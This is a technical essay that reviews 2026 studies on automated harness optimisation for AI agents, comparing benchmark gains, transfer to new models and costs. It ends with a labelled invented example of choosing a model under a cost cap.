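The VeRO study gives a fairly direct measure of what a narrow search space costs. In the Default configuration, the optimiser could rewrite all of the agent's code, while Resources Only and GEPA were two ways of searching the same narrow space of prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. Ursekar and colleagues report these averages over three runs:

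| Task | Starting agent | Resources Only | GEPA | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| MATH | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Default leads Resources Only by a total of 0.34 across the five tasks, and 0.28 of that comes from GAIA and retail. Default's wider search space brought no gain on MATH. A gap on GAIA is expected, because the agent starts without tools and an optimiser that can't write files can't give it any.

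Both narrow configurations trail Default by 0.07, which Ursekar and colleagues attribute to broader changes to the harness. The retail results support this explanation better than the GAIA results do. Neither narrow method got past 0.42 on retail, but GEPA reached 0.21 on GAIA without writing any code, so a better search of the narrow space could have closed two-thirds of the gap between Resources Only and Default on that task.

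A wider search space also seems to help on terminal tasks. Lin and colleagues compared their whole-harness search with two methods that change only the text the model reads. All three started at 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The text-only methods ended at 68.9% and 72.3%, and the whole-harness search ended at 77.0%.

However, permission to edit everything doesn't guarantee a gain. VeRO's Orchestrator configuration with GPT-5.2-Codex had access to all the code and averaged 0.52, lower than either narrow configuration. In the runs with VeRO's own agent, the variety of edits dropped sharply after the first attempt. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that optimisers go back to rewriting prompts when their bolder changes fail.

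Bold edits can also hurt performance on other tasks. One VeRO optimiser gave a simple research agent a tool for checking answers in several steps. The agent gained 5.75 percentage points on GAIA but lost 17.8 on SimpleQA, whose short questions didn't need the extra steps. Optimisers are bad at predicting this damage. In Lin and colleagues' system, about a third of the tasks that the optimiser predicted it would fix were fixed, roughly five times the rate for random guesses, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

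### Keeping the harness when the model changes

A company that fixes the target model will still replace that model one day. To see what happens to the harness, Ursekar and colleagues took the best versions from two Orchestrator configurations, which they had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini, and ran them on other models without further changes. In 22 combinations of task, optimiser and new model, the optimised harness beat the starting harness 12 times, lost 9 times and tied once. These are the changes in score for the harnesses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote:

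| Task | GPT-4.1 mini (original) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | +0.13 | +0.07 | not tested | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| GPQA | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.05 | not tested | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| SimpleQA | +0.11 | +0.02 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Retail | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.22 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

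The retail harness is clearly worth keeping. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret on test sets of 80 to 115 tasks. Some shrinkage was also to be expected, because the figures in the first column are the best of three runs and probably reflect some luck. On GAIA, the harnesses that GPT-5.2-Codex wrote lowered the scores of all four new models, but they had hardly helped GPT-4.1 mini there either.

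Lin and colleagues had more consistent results. They optimised their harness for GPT-5.4, but it also raised the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. These gains show that the harness works with other models, but they don't test it on other tasks, because the models attempted the same 89 tasks used in the search. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which were not used in the search, the optimised harness solved 75.6% and the starting harness 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the optimised harness used 12% fewer tokens.

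Neither study searched again with the new model, so both compare an old harness with no harness, which is an easier test than comparing it with a newly searched one. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models failed in different ways. Ministral 3 8B sometimes struggled with file-editing tools, while Qwen3-Coder-30B occasionally wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. They conclude that switching to another small model calls for a new search. Their searches cost at most $20 each, so the cheapest sound policy is probably to run a new search and include the old harness as a candidate.

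### A search that found nothing

A new search may have nothing left to find. Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026), in *Task-CoEvolve*, ran ten rounds of harness optimisation on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with each of three target models. They started from Terminus 2, a harness that engineers had already refined:

| Target model | Terminus 2 | Best version found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% | 42.7% | 7.9 |
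| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8% | 62.9% | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0.0 |

The other nine versions for DeepSeek scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. Choosing the highest of ten noisy scores usually makes a search look better than it is, so a best score no higher than the starting one suggests most of the edits hurt performance. Miyai and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less support from a harness.

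DeepSeek-V4-Flash did improve in Lin and colleagues' test, by 10.1 points, starting from a harness with a single shell tool. It began at 51.7% with that harness, compared with 70.8% with Terminus 2. The benchmark version may explain part of that difference, since GPT-5.4 with the single-tool harness scored 69.7% on the older version and about 75% on the newer one. The rest probably comes from Terminus 2. The model evidently benefits from a better harness than the simplest one, but Terminus 2 already provided most of that benefit. A study that fixes a strong model and starts from a refined harness may therefore leave no room for improvement by which to rank its optimisers.

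The main contribution of *Task-CoEvolve* is a cheaper way to search. A task that every version solves, or that none does, can't help to choose between them, so each round samples tasks with the weight

$$w_t = \max\big(\bar p_t(1-\bar p_t),\; \ell_t\big) + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n_t}}$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the share of past attempts that solved task $t$ and $n_t$ is the number of those attempts. The product $\bar p_t(1-\bar p_t)$ is largest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeeded. The constant $\ell_t$ keeps never-solved tasks in play, because a better harness may yet solve them, and the last term favours tasks with few attempts so far. The method then estimates the score on all $N$ tasks from the sample $\mathcal{S}$:

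$$\hat S(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \bar p_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{x_t(h) - \bar p_t}{\pi_t}$$

Here $x_t(h)$ is the result of harness $h$ on task $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the probability that the sample includes that task. The estimate starts from past success rates and corrects them with the new results, giving more weight to tasks that were less likely to be sampled. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this search cost $30 and took 11.5 hours, compared with $117 and 22.2 hours for a search that ran every task in every round. The harness it found solved 61.8% of tasks, one task fewer than the harness from the full search. At $30 per search, a company can afford to search again whenever it changes models.

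### More reliable or more capable

A higher score can mean that an agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already do, or that it can do new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. They separate the two by running each agent many times on the same tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $n$ attempts at task $i$, the estimated share of $N$ tasks that it would solve at least once in $k$ attempts is

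$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

A task that the agent solves in 16 of 64 attempts adds 0.25 to the sum for $k=1$ and 1 to the sum for $k=64$. Elicitation therefore raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@64, whereas expansion raises both.

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to optimise a harness for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They compared the model in this new harness with GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger, in the starting harness. One task was LawBench, where the agent predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. With a single attempt, the small model scored 16.05 points higher than the large one. The large model caught up at 11 attempts, and at 64 it had solved 60% of cases and the small model 56%. In the starting harness, the small model had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. In the new harness,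 it solved 49 of these and seven others. Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points that the new harness added to the small model's single-attempt score.

On HotpotQA, where an agent has to combine facts from several articles, optimised harnesses lifted Qwen3-8B above Qwen3-32B overall with one attempt per question. With 128 attempts at each hard question, the optimised agents solved 71% to 73%, the unoptimised agent 71% and the larger model 78%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 41 hard questions, so the larger model's lead may be just two or three questions. But all 40 harnesses from one search stayed below the larger model on these questions, and a second search weighted towards hard questions didn't change the number solved.

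Some harness gains come from expanding what the agent can do. In one example, the agent needed an article about George Litto to name the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness repeated the original question as its second search query and never found the article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness based its second query on the first article it retrieved, found the Litto article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. A harness seems able to expand an agent's abilities more when the agent can fetch information or act than when it only classifies a given text.

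Elicitation is worthwhile for the shop agent because each customer gets one attempt. A company whose agent fails on its hardest cases has a better reason to loosen the model rule. Kim and colleagues found that a larger model helped more than harness optimisation on the hard groups in text classification and HotpotQA. They also found that higher reasoning effort from the same model helped more than harness optimisation on the hard tasks in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps.

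### Extra computation is an easy gain too

If switching models counts as a trivial solution, it seems inconsistent to credit an optimiser for making the agent try five times. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the same agents with the same tools score higher if they make several attempts and keep the best, so a gain that appears to come from better design may come from more search.

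The evidence from Terminal-Bench favours the objection. Wang and colleagues gave harness optimisation and plain repetition five attempts each, with no test results to learn from, and harness optimisation did worse. They apparently didn't count the computation spent on analysing traces and rewriting the harness, so the comparison, if anything, gave harness optimisation an advantage.

Repeated attempts cost money on every task, while a company pays for a search once. In *Task-CoEvolve*, the full search with GPT-5.6 Luna made 890 runs for $117, or about 13 cents a run. At that rate, four extra attempts per task would cost about 53 cents, so the search would pay for itself after about 220 tasks. This assumes that the new harness costs no more to run and that one attempt with it works as well on new tasks as five with the old one.

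Wang and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to new tasks. They optimised the harness on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over three models, it solved 63.2% of the new tasks, the same share as the starting harness. They used Lin and colleagues' method, but with fewer rounds and without a component that looks up existing harnesses, so the result doesn't prove that the full method would fail. Given this result and the two-task gain on SWE-bench, there is little evidence that harnesses optimised on Terminal-Bench help with new tasks. VeRO's retail gain is stronger evidence for harness search, because it appeared on held-out tasks and remained when the model was changed.

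Repetition helped most on Terminal-Bench when tests showed which attempt had succeeded. When the model had to choose among its own attempts without tests, the gain was only about four points. Customer requests don't come with tests, and a shop agent can't issue several refunds for one request and then keep only the best.

On some tasks, improving the harness also helps more than an equal amount of repetition. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 2,000 actions under each method. It scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness as it played. Agents wrote tools to compare successive frames and track where they had been. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee and colleagues report that models at high reasoning effort with an improved harness beat the same models at their highest settings, at up to 60% lower cost. This is weaker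 evidence than the game scores, because language models judged the results on 30 invented research projects, and the same kind of judgement had guided the revisions.

An honest study should therefore report what the agent spends per task and include plain repetition at the same cost.

### Choosing a model under a cost limit

The strongest case for loosening the model rule comes from small models. Yang and colleagues took seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and testing websites, and optimised harnesses for three small open models. They compared these with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose harness:

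| Agent | Average accuracy | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, general harness | 89.7% | $1.735 | 181 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, general harness | 31.4% | $0.043 | 328 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, optimised harness | 80.2% | $0.071 | 135 s |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, optimised harness | 74.8% | $0.064 | 76 s |
| Ministral 3 8B, optimised harness | 25.0% | $0.099 | 172 s |

In a task about approving equipment budgets, the optimiser gave Gemma a fixed plan, fewer tools and a hook that stopped it from sending the same message twice. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%, at 8% of Gemini's cost. Gemma still scored far below Gemini at managing a shopping website, 45.6% against 76.7%. Harnesses helped most where every case followed the same procedure. When the researchers mixed more kinds of case into two of the tasks, the optimised agents' accuracy fell from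 89.1% to 68.0%.

The average costs slightly overstate the small models' advantage, because Yang and colleagues didn't optimise Gemini's harness and one expensive task accounts for much of Gemini's average. Without that task, the averages are about $1.06 for Gemini and $0.07 for Gemma. Yang and colleagues put the break-even point at about 13 tasks, based on a $20 search, but they ran three searches for each pair of task and model and kept the best, so the true figure is nearer 40. A company with thousands of tasks a month would still recover the cost quickly.

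Picking the model first and optimising afterwards is also risky, because optimisation can change which model performs better. In the general harness, Qwen wrote working website tests 31.4% of the time and Gemma 9.9%, so a team comparing them there would have chosen Qwen. After optimisation, Gemma led with 98.1% to Qwen's 93.6%.

The choice becomes harder when an agent uses several models. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, look for the assignment $\mathbf{c}$ of models to roles that maximises

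$$J(\mathbf{c}) = \text{performance}(\mathbf{c}) - \lambda_c\,\text{cost}(\mathbf{c}) - \lambda_\ell\,\text{latency}(\mathbf{c})$$

where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_\ell$ express how much the user minds expense and delay. They tried 81 combinations of planner and solver on HotpotQA. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, the agent answered 31.71% of questions correctly. With the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver, it answered 74.27%. Opus tended to answer from memory when it was supposed to plan, so the solver never used its search tools. A firmer instruction might have cured this, which is another reason to search over models and harnesses together. Where accuracy was about equal, the dearest combination cost 13 to 32 times as much as the cheapest.

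A search can also leave the final trade-off to the user. *HarnessPro* (2026) returns light, medium and heavy harnesses that differ in success rate and cost. *Agent Optimization* (Yap, 2026) describes a commercial tool from the software company LaunchDarkly. A team lists the models that a search may try, and the search can look for the cheapest or fastest one that meets the team's quality standard.

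### How quickly a fixed model goes out of date

The price of a given level of performance has been falling fast. The research group Epoch AI measured the decline on six benchmarks over three years and found that it ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest drops came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI is less sure that those will continue.

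*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites lower estimates, with prices falling 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for another. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model chosen for its price would look expensive within a year or two. That is acceptable for a benchmark that only ranks optimisers, but a company that keeps the same model for years overpays on every task.

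### Four designs for one agent

Suppose a shop runs its agent on model A and could switch to B, C or D. All the scores and prices in this example are invented. Costs are in cents per conversation, including every call the agent makes:

| Model | Starting harness | Cost | Harness optimised for this model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.55 | 5 | 0.72 | 7 |
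| D | 0.70 | 20 | 0.80 | 26 |

If each model gets its own search of 800 conversations, at the price of its optimised agent, four designs give these results:

| Design | Result | Cost of searching | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model, A | A, 0.60 | $16 | How well does the optimiser improve a given agent? |
| Short list, A and B | B, 0.66 | $28 | Which approved model makes the best agent? |
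| Any model, at most 10 cents per conversation | C, 0.72 | $84 | What is the best agent within the budget? |
| Grid of all four models with both harnesses | All eight scores | $292 | How much comes from the model and how much from the harness? |

Fixing the model is suitable for comparing optimisers, because they all start at 0.40 and none of the 0.20 gain comes from a change of model. But the shop would end up with a worse and more expensive agent than it could get with B.

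A short list of allowed models suits a company that has contracts with a few vendors, but it works only if each model gets a proper search. A quick trial with the starting harness would favour model A. Dividing eight evaluations among several models would leave few for each, which matters on tasks like VeRO's retail task, where scores rose with the evaluation budget.

The cost cap applies equally to a stronger model and extra computation. Ten cents pays for one conversation with C or five with A, and the optimiser has to find out which is better. The limit must apply to the whole conversation, because a cheap model that makes thirty calls can cost more than an expensive one that makes two. The full gain of 0.32 over the starting agent shouldn't be credited to the optimiser, because 0.15 of it comes from moving the unedited harness to C.

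Setting a cost cap also means guessing what a success is worth. D solves eight more conversations per hundred than C and costs 19 cents more per conversation. If a solved conversation is worth more than about $2.40 to the shop, D is the better buy, but the 10-cent cap excludes it. If it is worth less than about 92 cents, B is better than C. A company that can estimate this value should maximise value minus cost, as in Hua and colleagues' formula, and keep a hard limit only for a budget it can't exceed.

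The grid costs the most, and D accounts for over two-thirds of the bill, but the grid also contains the answers to the other three questions. It shows that the same optimiser adds 0.31 on B and 0.10 on D, a difference that a single figure for lift would hide. It also suits a benchmark that has to last, because researchers can add a column when a new model appears and keep an old one for comparison with earlier results. The old model should have downloadable weights, so that no vendor can withdraw it.
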